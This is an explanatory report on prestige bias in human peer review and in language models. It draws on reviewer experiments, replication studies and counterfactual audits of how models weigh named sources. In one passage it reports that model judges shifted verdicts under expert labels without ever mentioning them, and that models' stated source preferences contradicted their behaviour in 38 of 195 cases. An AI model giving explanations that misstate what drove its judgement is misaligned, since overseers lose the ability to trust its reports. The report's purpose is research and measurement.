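# Prestige bias in training text and human ratings, and how readily language models believe high-status sources

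## What prestige bias is and how a language model could acquire it

Prestige bias is the tendency to judge the same work more favourably because its author, institution or venue has high status. It matters most in peer review. In one experiment, the editor of a finance journal invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42 citations. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports that 65 percent of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48 percent when they saw no name and 23 percent when they saw Smith's.

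Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now summarise, rank and review research. They learned from human-written text and, in part, from human ratings. Does a model's assessment of a paper depend on the content or on the name attached to it? And does a respected name lead it to accept claims it should check?

The second question concerns credulity, a readiness to accept claims without adequate support. Authority bias is a shift towards an answer, right or wrong, because an expert or official source is said to endorse it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news writing, counts an endorsement as authority bias when it replaces evidence. An invented nutrition expert who calls a new formula "potentially devastating" for children would count, but not if the expert instead reported a 12 percent rise in adverse outcomes and gave the sample size and the study.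 Because authority varies in degree, *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tests models with endorsers at four levels of expertise.

Prestige bias and credulity can occur separately. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name were harsher than reviewers who saw no name, so part of the bias was excess doubt about an unknown author. A model that believed every confident sentence would be credulous regardless of the source's status. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses a distinction from the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues between vigilance about who is speaking and vigilance about whether what they say is coherent. It found that six models could reliably spot fabricated statistics in isolation, yet treated them as valid when combining several sources.

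### Why people defer to prestige

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. Merton named this pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more. He thought the effect was partly useful, because any one chemist read about half of 1 percent of the articles in chemistry journals, and an author's reputation helped readers choose. But he thought it did harm when reputation became an "idol of authority". For example, a British Association committee turned down a manuscript that was missing Lord Rayleigh's name, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Merton admitted that almost nobody knew how often this happened.

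Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argue that the same habit was useful in human evolution because people who could identify and copy the most successful members of their group acquired better skills. Learners deferred to these successful people in return for access to them, and newcomers could then see whom to copy by watching who received deference. Prestige in this sense is deference that people give freely, unlike dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it. Writers in this field, including Chellappoo (2020) in *Rethinking prestige bias*, use "prestige bias" for the copying itself. This report uses the term more narrowly, for a bias in how people and language models judge a piece of work.

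Copying prestigious people is useful when skill is hard to observe and prestige tracks it. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019) found mixed evidence that prestige tracks skill. Among Hadza hunters in Tanzania, prestige predicted three of four measures of hunting ability. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found no link between prestige and knowledge of medicinal plants. The paper also describes a laboratory game in which players designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other players had looked at each design. Players copied the designs that drew attention. In the last round they could also see the actual scores, but they still used attention about as much as scores, although attention did not track success in the game. The earlier rounds may have trained them to do so. Language models might similarly keep relying on prestige when better evidence is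 available.

### What travels with prestige

An experiment that varies prestige carelessly also varies something else. The concept closest to prestige is expertise. An expert's claims in a field tend to be right, while a prestigious person is one whom others treat with respect. That respect often comes from expertise, but it can exceed the person's skill or extend to fields where they have none. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits an earlier benchmark with separating two faults. The first is misjudging a source, as when a model overrates a famous newspaper. The second is failing to use a correct estimate, as when a model rates a newspaper as poor but repeats its story anyway. Better information about newspapers would not fix the second fault.

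Formal style also tends to accompany prestige, since prestigious institutions publish a great deal of polished prose. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, controlled for style by putting conflicting facts about fictional people and places into plain tables and changing only the named source. Across 13 models, governments ranked above newspapers overall, with private individuals and social media users below both. Popularity needs separate treatment because a tabloid can have millions of readers and little standing. In the same experiments, all the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while an academic title before a person's name had only a weak effect.

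Merely adding a citation can also affect a model's answers. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims, using venues from four tiers of prestige. Adding a citation raised the average error rate of all seven models, but the venue's tier made a negligible difference. Errors rose most when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, and three of the models made fewer errors on false claims that had one, so the effect was not simply gullibility. A model that makes more errors when it sees a citation may be reacting to the format, whatever the journal's rank.

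### When trusting a source is reasonable

Deference can be correct, and probability theory gives the amount. Suppose a claim starts at 50 percent and a source that is right 80 percent of the time asserts it. Take this to mean that the source would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(true | asserted) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

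How much to believe a claim depends on how likely it seemed beforehand as well as on the source. If a good source's report should raise belief in one claim from 50 to 80 percent, the same source's report should raise belief in a more surprising claim from 10 percent to only about 31 percent. A reader who jumps to 80 percent whenever a good source makes a claim is therefore too credulous about surprising claims.

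All this assumes that the reader knows only who made the claim. Once the reader can see the argument, the source matters less. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and while it is running the pavement is slippery 90 percent of the time. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 percent. If they learn that the sprinkler is running, they should raise that to 90 percent. Knowing that it is also night doesn't change this estimate, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

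Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for experts. Truth tends to produce good arguments, and good arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists somewhere. A reader who has fully assessed the argument already has what the expert's belief was evidence for:

P(true | content, source) = P(true | content)

Statisticians call this screening off. It requires that the reader understand the whole argument and that the source know nothing relevant beyond it. Yudkowsky concedes that readers never quite meet this condition. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take decades of experience. Readers of an empirical paper fall further short, because they see the reported results but not how carefully the team collected the data or how many analyses it discarded.

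The source should get less weight as the reader's own check improves. For example, suppose again that the claim has a 50 percent chance of being true at the start, that it passes the reader's check, and that the source is right 80 percent of the time and errs independently of the reader.

| Accuracy of the reader's own check | Belief after the check alone | Belief after the source also asserts it | Added by the source |
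|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| 99% | 99% | 99.7% | under 1 point |

So a reader who can only partly check a paper can reasonably give some weight to a famous name. How much depends on whether prestige predicts reliability, which has to be judged from the replication record. Giving weight to the name is harder to defend on points the reader can see in full. The reviewers in the finance experiment could see the manuscript's organisation and figures for themselves, but they still rated both higher under Smith's name.

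### How a language model is made

A developer first collects a pretraining corpus, a huge body of text from web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The corpus already reflects status, because well-known universities and journals appear in it more often than obscure ones and other writers quote them more. For *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the authors' names from ten recent papers, but OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. Preprints and press coverage had put the titles and names in the corpus, although the published versions appeared after the model's training data ended.

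The developer then removes duplicates and spam from the text. Many developers also train a small classifier on examples of good writing, such as encyclopedia articles, and keep the pages it scores highly. This selects for edited, formal prose, and so probably for the institutions that produce it. Some developers also repeat favoured sources in the training data.

In pretraining, the model adjusts its internal numbers to predict each next word, or fragment of a word, in this text. It minimises the sum of −log P(next word | preceding words), which does not measure whether the text is true. If writers usually follow "researchers at Harvard found" with acceptance and "a self-published report claims" with doubt, a model lowers its error by reproducing both attitudes. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) proposes that models absorb "latent source preferences" of this kind, and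 finds strong ones that correlate across models. Shared web text would explain the correlation, but so might similar methods in later training.

That later training, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. In a common version, people or other models compare two answers to the same question, and each comparison becomes a preference label. Raters with a few minutes per answer cannot check everything, and a reference to a respected journal is easy to notice. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score r that reproduces the labels, usually through this formula:

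P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose two answers have equally good content, but one names a famous journal and raters choose it 60 percent of the time. The reward model fits this preference with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. When the developer trains the assistant to earn higher scores, the assistant can raise its score by that 0.41 by naming a journal, whatever the rest of the answer contains. This directly teaches the assistant a way of writing, and a separate test is needed to find out whether it also becomes more trusting when it reads other people's claims. A reward model or an LLM judge (a language model that rates texts in place of a person) would apply the preference directly in its scores.

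A model can acquire prestige bias even without biased raters. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models as agents that search for items such as products, hotels and papers. It finds that if one site's items really are better on average, training that rewards choosing better items can teach a model to choose by site. Models also relied on preconceptions about the source when information was missing. Supplying the information reduced the preference, as the Bayesian account predicts. But that account does not justify all of the preference the study found. When the better item came from a disfavoured source, the models chose an item from a favoured source about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one requirement fewer.

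Post-training can also remove a bias. Howell and colleagues suggest that developers have corrected for biases about race and gender but not institutional status. They infer this from the pattern of results across audits and have not seen how the developers trained the models.

### What changing the name can show

The main tool for detecting prestige bias is the counterfactual audit, which keeps the content fixed, changes only the name, institution or source, and measures how the verdict changes. Economists developed the method by sending employers comparable résumés under different names. It works better on language models than on employers, because a model queried in a new session has no memory of the previous version. Howell and colleagues combined 40 invented author names, four universities and ten papers, and ran each combination 50 times, for 80,000 responses per prompt. They paired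 Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, to keep region constant while varying prestige. They also reworded titles and abstracts until the model stopped recognising the papers.

The simplest result is a flip rate, the share of answers that change when only the source information changes. Schuster and colleagues use a finer measure, the change in the probability that the model gives to an answer:

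source preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

They run every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option for its position.

Asking a model whether names sway it is a poor substitute for testing its behavior. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), labels attributing an answer to an expert or an unknown source shifted the verdicts of model judges, but the judges' written explanations almost never mentioned the labels. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which source was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it had acted on.

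A test can reveal a model's preference only if the task lets the model express one. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who receives requests for articles, data or a CV. When the requests came one at a time, every model approved every one. Preferences appeared only when the professor could help just one of two people. Three large commercial models then favoured requesters from the Global South. That preference was weak or absent when the two requesters' countries had equal incomes, so the models had been responding mostly to poverty rather than region. Models may likewise treat a university's name as a sign of wealth, selectivity or location.

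It is harder to establish whether a shift is unreasonable than whether it exists. Howell and colleagues argue that, with identical manuscripts, affiliation carries no information about the work, so any effect it has is bias. That is true for the experimenters, who assigned the affiliations at random, but the model has no way to detect this. If it can assess only part of a manuscript, it may be using the affiliation as evidence about the rest, as a careful human reader might. The audit measures how much the affiliation changes the verdict. Showing that the change is excessive requires further evidence about how well prestige predicts quality and how much of the content the model could have checked for itself.

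An audit of a finished model also can't show which stage of training produced the bias. The two small open-weight models that AlDahoul and colleagues tested favoured requesters from the Global North, while the large models did the opposite. The small and large models differed in size, training data and post-training, so the study offers its explanations as hypotheses. Separating the stages requires intervening in training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a method called cross-tuning, in which models with different pretraining are each finetuned on the same set of instruction datasets. If a bias stays with the pretrained model whichever dataset is used, it came from pretraining. If models finetuned on the same dataset end up with similar biases, the dataset is the likelier source. A mixed pattern suggests that pretraining and the dataset interact.

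## Experiments in which human reviewers judged the same paper under different names

A pretraining corpus can pass on prestige bias only if the people who wrote the text had it. The best evidence on whether they did comes from experiments in which reviewers assess the same paper under different names, or in which some reviewers see the authors' names and others don't. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

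### The Nobel laureate and the novice

The finance experiment with Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua is the clearest case because Huber and colleagues designed it to measure the advantage of a famous name separately from the penalty for an unknown one. Smith and Inoua were co-authors at the same institute, so Huber and colleagues could truthfully list either one alone as the corresponding author without changing the institution. The pair had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not identify them by searching for its title.

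The name in the invitation affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5 percent accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7 percent when it named no author and 28.5 percent when it named Inoua. To keep this self-selection out of the main comparison, Huber and colleagues used only 313 of their 534 reports, all from reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author. These reviewers then saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on the manuscript.

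| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

A fifth of the reviewers who saw Smith's name would have published the paper without changes, compared with about one in fifty of the other reviewers. Those who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions. The penalty for Inoua's name was less consistent and was statistically significant in only three of the six ratings of the manuscript.

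Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed that a paper by Smith must be good. They doubt that personal loyalty explains the result, since few reviewers are likely to know Smith, and none could win favour with an anonymous report. More experienced reviewers were no less affected by the name.

In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation often names the author, which helps unknown authors a little. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder than those who learned the name later. With this self-selection included, Inoua's disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used a single manuscript and an extreme contrast in the authors' prominence, so its percentages shouldn't be read as typical.

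### Famous authors in ordinary review

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested how authors' names affected reviews of real submissions to a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into a group that saw authors' names and a group that did not. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each group. They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then checked whether names predicted the other group's recommendations after accounting for that measure.

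When reviewers could see names, having a famous author (someone with at least three earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications overall) multiplied a paper's odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for an author from a top-50 university and 2.10 for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30 percent chance of a positive recommendation, these figures imply chances of about 41, 40 and 47 percent. Average scores did not differ significantly between reviewers who saw names and those who did not.

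*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this analysis can report a bias when reviewers are responding only to quality. Suppose papers from top universities really are better on average. Two blinded reviewers capture only part of that difference, because reviewers disagree a great deal (at WSDM, the correlation between two blinded reviewers of the same paper was only 0.38). The rest of the difference can then appear in the statistical model as an effect of the university's name. In simulations with no bias, a test meant to raise a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time could do so half the time or more.

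The two groups may also have brought different interests to the same paper, because WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they want and only one group could see author names when bidding. This criticism from Stelmakh and colleagues makes the three multipliers weaker evidence than the finance result, where everyone read the same manuscript, though Stelmakh and colleagues don't argue that the WSDM bias was absent.

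In a 2016 trial at an orthopaedics journal, Kanu Okike and colleagues had reviewers judge the same manuscript, an invented study of communication during surgery with five subtle errors planted in it. The supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) reports that 62 reviewers saw these names and 57 did not. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87 percent of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who did not. Seeing the names also raised ratings of the methods and most other parts of the paper by around 1 point on a 10-point scale.

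The five planted errors help test whether a famous name leads reviewers to check less carefully. If it does, those who saw the names should have caught fewer errors, but the two groups caught the same number. Both found fewer than one on average, however, which left little room for a difference to appear. Okike told Retraction Watch that the team had made the errors subtle on purpose, and that reviewers may have been concentrating on larger issues. The famous names raised reviewers' opinion of a flawed paper, but it's unclear whether they also reduced checking. The trial also can't measure a penalty for obscurity, because it had no version with unknown authors.

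An older and much larger trial covered 1,498 papers submitted to the American Economic Review from 1987 to 1989. The journal hid the author's name on every other paper it received. Blank (1991), in *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing*, reports that referees were more critical and acceptance rates lower when referees did not know who the author was. Hiding the name made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities, but it lowered acceptance rates for authors at universities just below the top and for those outside academia. Snodgrass, in the literature review *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*, puts the fall at more than 7 percentage points for some of these groups.

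Snodgrass suggests that editorial judgement matters most for these papers. A reviewer who is sure that a paper is excellent or hopeless has little reason to consider the author's name. This fits the Bayesian account of deference, but Blank's experiment did not test that account directly.

### The resubmitted psychology articles

The most famous study of prestige in peer review, conducted by the psychologists Peters and Ceci and dated 1982, is one of the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles by researchers at prestigious American departments and replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often for what reviewers called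 "serious methodological flaws".

Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under the original names, so their study had no control group. This matters because peer review is inconsistent even when nobody changes the names. Tomkins and colleagues describe an experiment at NIPS, a machine learning conference, in which some papers went through two parallel reviews. The results implied that a second committee would accept only 38 to 64 percent of the papers the first had accepted.

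As a rough check, if each of the nine psychology articles had a 64 percent chance of a second acceptance, eight or more rejections would occur by luck about 0.2 percent of the time. With a 38 percent chance, that rises to about 9 percent. If the journals had chosen at random while rejecting around 80 percent of submissions, as they usually did, it would be 44 percent. Inconsistent reviewing could therefore account for much of the result, though probably not all. The delay may also have made the findings seem less new, but that would not explain the complaints about methods. Because Peters and Ceci changed the author and the institution together, the study can't separate their effects.

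### Null results and newer trials

Some experiments have found no prestige effect. Snodgrass describes a 1978 study by Mahoney and colleagues, who sent manuscripts to 68 volunteer reviewers from two psychology journals. Half the manuscripts supposedly came from a prestigious university and half from a relatively unknown college, but the stated institution had no significant effect on any measure. With so few reviewers, the study could easily have missed a modest bias.

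In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked a large sample of 4,147 scientists in six disciplines, from astronomy to public health, to rate an abstract that appeared to come from a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university abroad. Average ratings barely differed. The confidence interval ruled out any effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual conventions. One of the few significant differences was the opposite of prestige bias, with political scientists less likely to choose an abstract for a conference when it appeared to come from the high-status university.

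Nielsen and colleagues caution that their participants were answering a survey, and no real decision depended on their answers. The researchers also told participants to read the abstract carefully, whereas a busy scientist might skip work from an unfamiliar university. The study is still strong evidence that a university's name doesn't automatically change how scientists judge a short text.

*The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) examines reviews from ITCS 2023, a conference on theoretical computer science, where reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting a first review and could then change it. Reviewers changed the overall score in only 7.1 percent of the 451 reviews analysed, and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions. Perhaps reviewers rely less on names once they have reached a verdict. But they also knew that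 researchers would analyse their changes, which may have discouraged them from revising a score because of the authors' names.

The most informative recent trial, Uchida's *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (2025), avoids the assignment problem at WSDM. At a computational neuroscience conference, it randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. Hiding names significantly narrowed the score gaps between students and senior researchers, and between top-20 institutions and the rest.

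Uchida also tested whether the names had been useful. If reviewers used them rationally, as evidence of quality, then scores from reviewers who saw the names should predict a paper's later success better. In the CEPR column *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), Uchida reports that scores given with and without names predicted citations and publication over the next five years equally well. The Matthew effect should itself bring famous authors more citations and so favour the scores given with names, which makes this a demanding test.

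A second experiment at the same conference asked reviewers what they expected of each paper. Reviewers were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks. Together these beliefs accounted for the whole gap between students and senior researchers. But reviewers' beliefs did not explain the gap between institutions, which looked more like a plain preference for top-ranked ones. That conclusion depends on a statistical model of how reviewers score papers, so it's less secure than the finding that the gap shrank.

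*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment by Tim Pleskac and colleagues on 530 conference submissions, had more mixed results. Single-blind review favoured papers with more senior co-authors, but also papers whose first authors were PhD students. The two systems agreed on only 40 percent of the top-rated submissions, partly because reviewers are inconsistent under either system. As in Uchida's trial, seeing the names did not help reviewers predict which papers would be published.

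### Why the estimates differ

Several of these results can be compared by the factor by which a status cue multiplies the odds of a favourable judgement, where 1 means no effect. The first three figures below follow from the percentages above, and Blank's comes from a recalculation by Tomkins and colleagues.

| Experiment | Status cue | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, finance | Nobel laureate, compared with no name | 3.2 |
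| Huber and colleagues, finance | Unknown author, compared with no name | 0.5 |
| Okike and colleagues, orthopaedics | Two eminent surgeons, compared with no name | 3.1 |
| Tomkins and colleagues, computer science | Famous author | 1.63 |
| Tomkins and colleagues, computer science | Top-50 university | 1.58 |
| Blank, economics | Top-50 institution | 1.02 |
| Nielsen and colleagues, six fields | University or country status | Between 0.68 and 1.35 |

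The effects are largest for very famous individuals and smallest for institutions. This is plausible because a university employs researchers of widely varying ability, so its name is weaker evidence of any one paper's quality. The studies also differed in what reviewers read. Reviewers of a full manuscript have to judge many things they can't easily verify, while the scientists in the survey by Nielsen and colleagues rated a single abstract.

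Most trials cover a single journal or conference and differ from each other in several ways at once, so it's hard to attribute the remaining differences in their results to the field. Nielsen and colleagues, however, ran the same experiment in six disciplines and found little sign of bias in any of them. This suggests that the kind of judgement and the fame of the author matter more than the discipline, at least for short texts.

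Estimates also depend on whether blinding works. Reviewers often recognise the author from the topic, the references or a talk they attended. In Blank's trial, referees correctly identified 45.6 percent of the authors whose names the journal had removed. If a reviewer who recognises the author behaves exactly like one who was shown the name, then:

measured effect = (1 − share of blinded reviewers who identify the author) × true effect

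With Blank's figure, the trial would detect only a little over half of the true effect, and probably less for famous authors. Snodgrass describes a 1998 trial at five biomedical journals in which blinding succeeded for only 53 percent of manuscripts when the other, unblinded reviewer knew the author, compared with 79 percent when that reviewer did not. This may partly explain why Blank found so little change for top-ranked universities.

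The internet has made it easier for reviewers to identify authors. Shah cites a study of two leading computer science conferences in which more than a third of reviewers searched online for a paper they were reviewing. The American Economic Association adopted double-blind review after Blank's experiment, but announced in 2011 that it would abandon it, partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. In February 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics, whose conferences publish much of the research on language models, dropped its restrictions on posting papers during review (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026, *The Double Bind*).

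When IOP Publishing encouraged but did not require authors to anonymise submissions to its physics journals, the most prestigious authors were less likely to do so, according to The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*. A reviewer who notices this pattern could take a missing name as a sign of low status. Even so, Shah reports that the policy raised the acceptance rate for less prestigious authors by 5.6 percent.

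### From peer review to training text

A language model's training text includes published papers but few of the reviewers' judgements behind them. The finance experiment suggests how a reviewer's bias could affect which papers reach that text. At that journal, 93 percent of papers that received a "revise" decision in the first round were later published. If the editor had followed a single reviewer chosen at random, and the same rate applied, the journal would have published the manuscript about 73 percent of the time under Smith's name and 32 percent under Inoua's. The published version would carry the journal's name, and neither a person nor a model could tell from it how much the author's name had contributed to its acceptance.

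However, rejected papers are more often published elsewhere than left unpublished. Physics Today's *Resubmitted articles more frequently cited than nonrejected ones* (2012) summarises a study of more than 80,000 bioscience articles by Vincent Calcagno and colleagues. Papers rejected by a high-impact journal generally went to lower-impact ones. A corpus may therefore still contain the unknown author's paper, but under a less prestigious journal's name. The rejected articles were also cited more on average than those that had not been rejected, so later readers do not simply repeat the first reviewers' verdicts.

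Reviews enter a training corpus only if a journal or conference publishes them, and reviews from venues that conceal authors' identities well should carry less prestige bias. Blinding does not reduce this bias in citations, because researchers normally know whose work they are citing. Nielsen and colleagues raise the possibility that scientists read papers from lower-status universities but credit the ideas to better-known sources. Their experiment could not detect this.

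None of these trials tracked whether its papers entered a training corpus. They mostly measured reviewers' recommendations, before editors made decisions, authors resubmitted elsewhere and developers filtered the text. Each of those later steps could strengthen or weaken the bias, and nobody has measured how much of it remains in the training text.

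## Whether prestigious and highly cited research is more reliable

Favouring a famous name is a mistake only if the name is a poor guide to the quality of the work, or if the reviewer counts it on top of evidence they have already seen. The best way to test whether prestige is a good guide is replication, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data to see whether they get the same result. If prestigious and highly cited research is more reliable, results from eminent authors, leading universities and top journals should replicate more often than others, and so should results that many other papers cite.

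### Citations

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered leading psychology and economics journals and *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, a gap of about 16 a year. The gap persisted after the failures became public. Only 12 percent of later citations to the failed studies acknowledged the failure, so a person reading those citations, or a language model trained on them, would seldom come across it.

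Experts had doubted many of these results in advance. Researchers had bet on which studies would replicate, and the papers they bet against had more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors apply lower standards to interesting results, but they couldn't test this because they had no data on papers the journals rejected. Suppose a journal rejects only papers that are neither surprising nor reliable. Any unreliable paper it publishes will then be a surprising one.

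| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 25 accepted | 25 accepted |
| Unsurprising | 25 accepted | 25 rejected |

Among the submissions, surprising papers are as likely to be reliable as unsurprising ones. But among the papers the journal accepts, only half of the surprising ones are reliable, compared with all of the unsurprising ones. If surprising papers attract more citations, the journal's more cited papers are less likely to be reliable. Acceptance by the journal is still evidence of reliability, since 67 percent of accepted papers are reliable, compared with 50 percent of submissions.

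The citation gap may not hold generally. In the psychology project alone, it was small and not statistically significant. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, analysed 190 replication attempts from several projects, of which 80 succeeded. Their data favoured no relationship between citations and replication over a relationship by about 75 to 1. High citation counts therefore seem closer to uninformative than to a sign that a finding will fail to replicate.

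Papers are cited slightly less after they fail to replicate. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14 percent. Many famous results are never retested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies and found an eligible replication for only 24 of them.

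### Journals, universities and authors

Brembs (2018), in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, argues that methodological quality does not rise with a journal's rank and may fall in several fields. Readers might find more errors in famous journals simply because more people read them, so Brembs relies on measurable features of the studies themselves, such as statistical power (the chance that a study will detect a real effect). Dougherty and Horne cite earlier work in social psychology and cognitive neuroscience that found a correlation of about −0.42 between power and a journal's impact factor (the average number of citations its recent articles receive). Brembs corrected several errors in the article in a 2018 *Corrigendum*. Brembs is also a campaigner, and in *Reliable novelty* (2019) proposes replacing traditional journals altogether.

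Dougherty and Horne's own results are more mixed. They used data from software that had rechecked the statistics in 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Such errors fell from roughly 4 per 100 tests in the lowest-impact journals to just under 2 in the highest. Most of that drop occurred among journals with an impact factor below 2. However, the statistical evidence behind significant results was slightly weaker in high-impact journals. Results from these journals also replicated less often, though the evidence was inconclusive. Perhaps high-impact journals check papers more carefully but also prefer surprising claims.

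In finance, some evidence favours top journals. For *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-estimate the main claims of 324 papers using many defensible combinations of data and methods. The papers all drew on 13 natural experiments, such as a change in trading rules that affected only some companies. On average, 25 percent of the alternative analyses supported the published claim. Among papers on the same natural experiment, this share was 8 percentage points higher in top journals than in journals outside two standard lists, but the difference was on the border of statistical significance. The advantage was clearer on a second measure of robustness. But when Gao and Xiao considered all the papers' characteristics together, the journal was not among the five that stood out.

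An author's record may be a better guide to a paper's reliability than the prestige of the university or journal. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, used a machine learning model to estimate how likely papers were to replicate. According to *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology*, the researchers trained the model on 388 manual replication studies, then applied it to more than 14,000 articles. Papers by authors with more publications and citations had a higher estimated chance of replicating. The estimates were unrelated to the prestige of the author's university or the paper's citations, while media attention was associated with a higher chance of failure.

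This partly supports the reviewers in the earlier experiments, who responded more strongly to famous individuals than to institutions. But Wu and colleagues used a model to estimate replicability from the text of papers, and did not test most of the papers directly. If experienced authors write in a recognisable way, the model may have picked up their style.

The largest recent test is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They replicated 49.3 percent of the papers by the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10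 in the replications. The journals were all fairly prominent, so a paper in a well-known journal had about an even chance of replicating. The study can't show whether papers in obscure journals would do worse.

SCORE also looked for easier ways to judge whether findings are repeatable. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues report that measures of repeatability were only weakly related to other possible signs of credibility, with a median correlation of 0.08. If a status cue divided papers into two equal groups and had this correlation with replication, about 53 percent of papers in the favoured group would replicate, compared with 45 percent in the other.

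People who assessed the claims did much better. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two groups of forecasters predicted replication outcomes with success rates of 76 and 78 percent. The forecasters may have used names and journals as well as content. Three automated methods were not consistently effective, which is another reason to be cautious about the machine estimates from Wu and colleagues.

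Open data and code are a more promising sign. When SCORE's analysts had both, they could at least approximately reproduce the results of 91 percent of papers, compared with 38 percent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Reproducing a result means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, which is a weaker test than replication, and sharing materials makes it easier. But publication in a prestigious journal does not replace this check. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes a project on 64 recent articles in *Psychological Science*, a leading journal. Starting from the raw data, teams could fully reproduce only 28.4 percent.

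### How far replication measures truth

A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim was false. The new study may have missed a real effect by chance, or its participants may have differed from the original ones in a way that affected the result. A successful replication can also mislead, because both studies may share the same flaw. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication to their results and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, depending on the definition.

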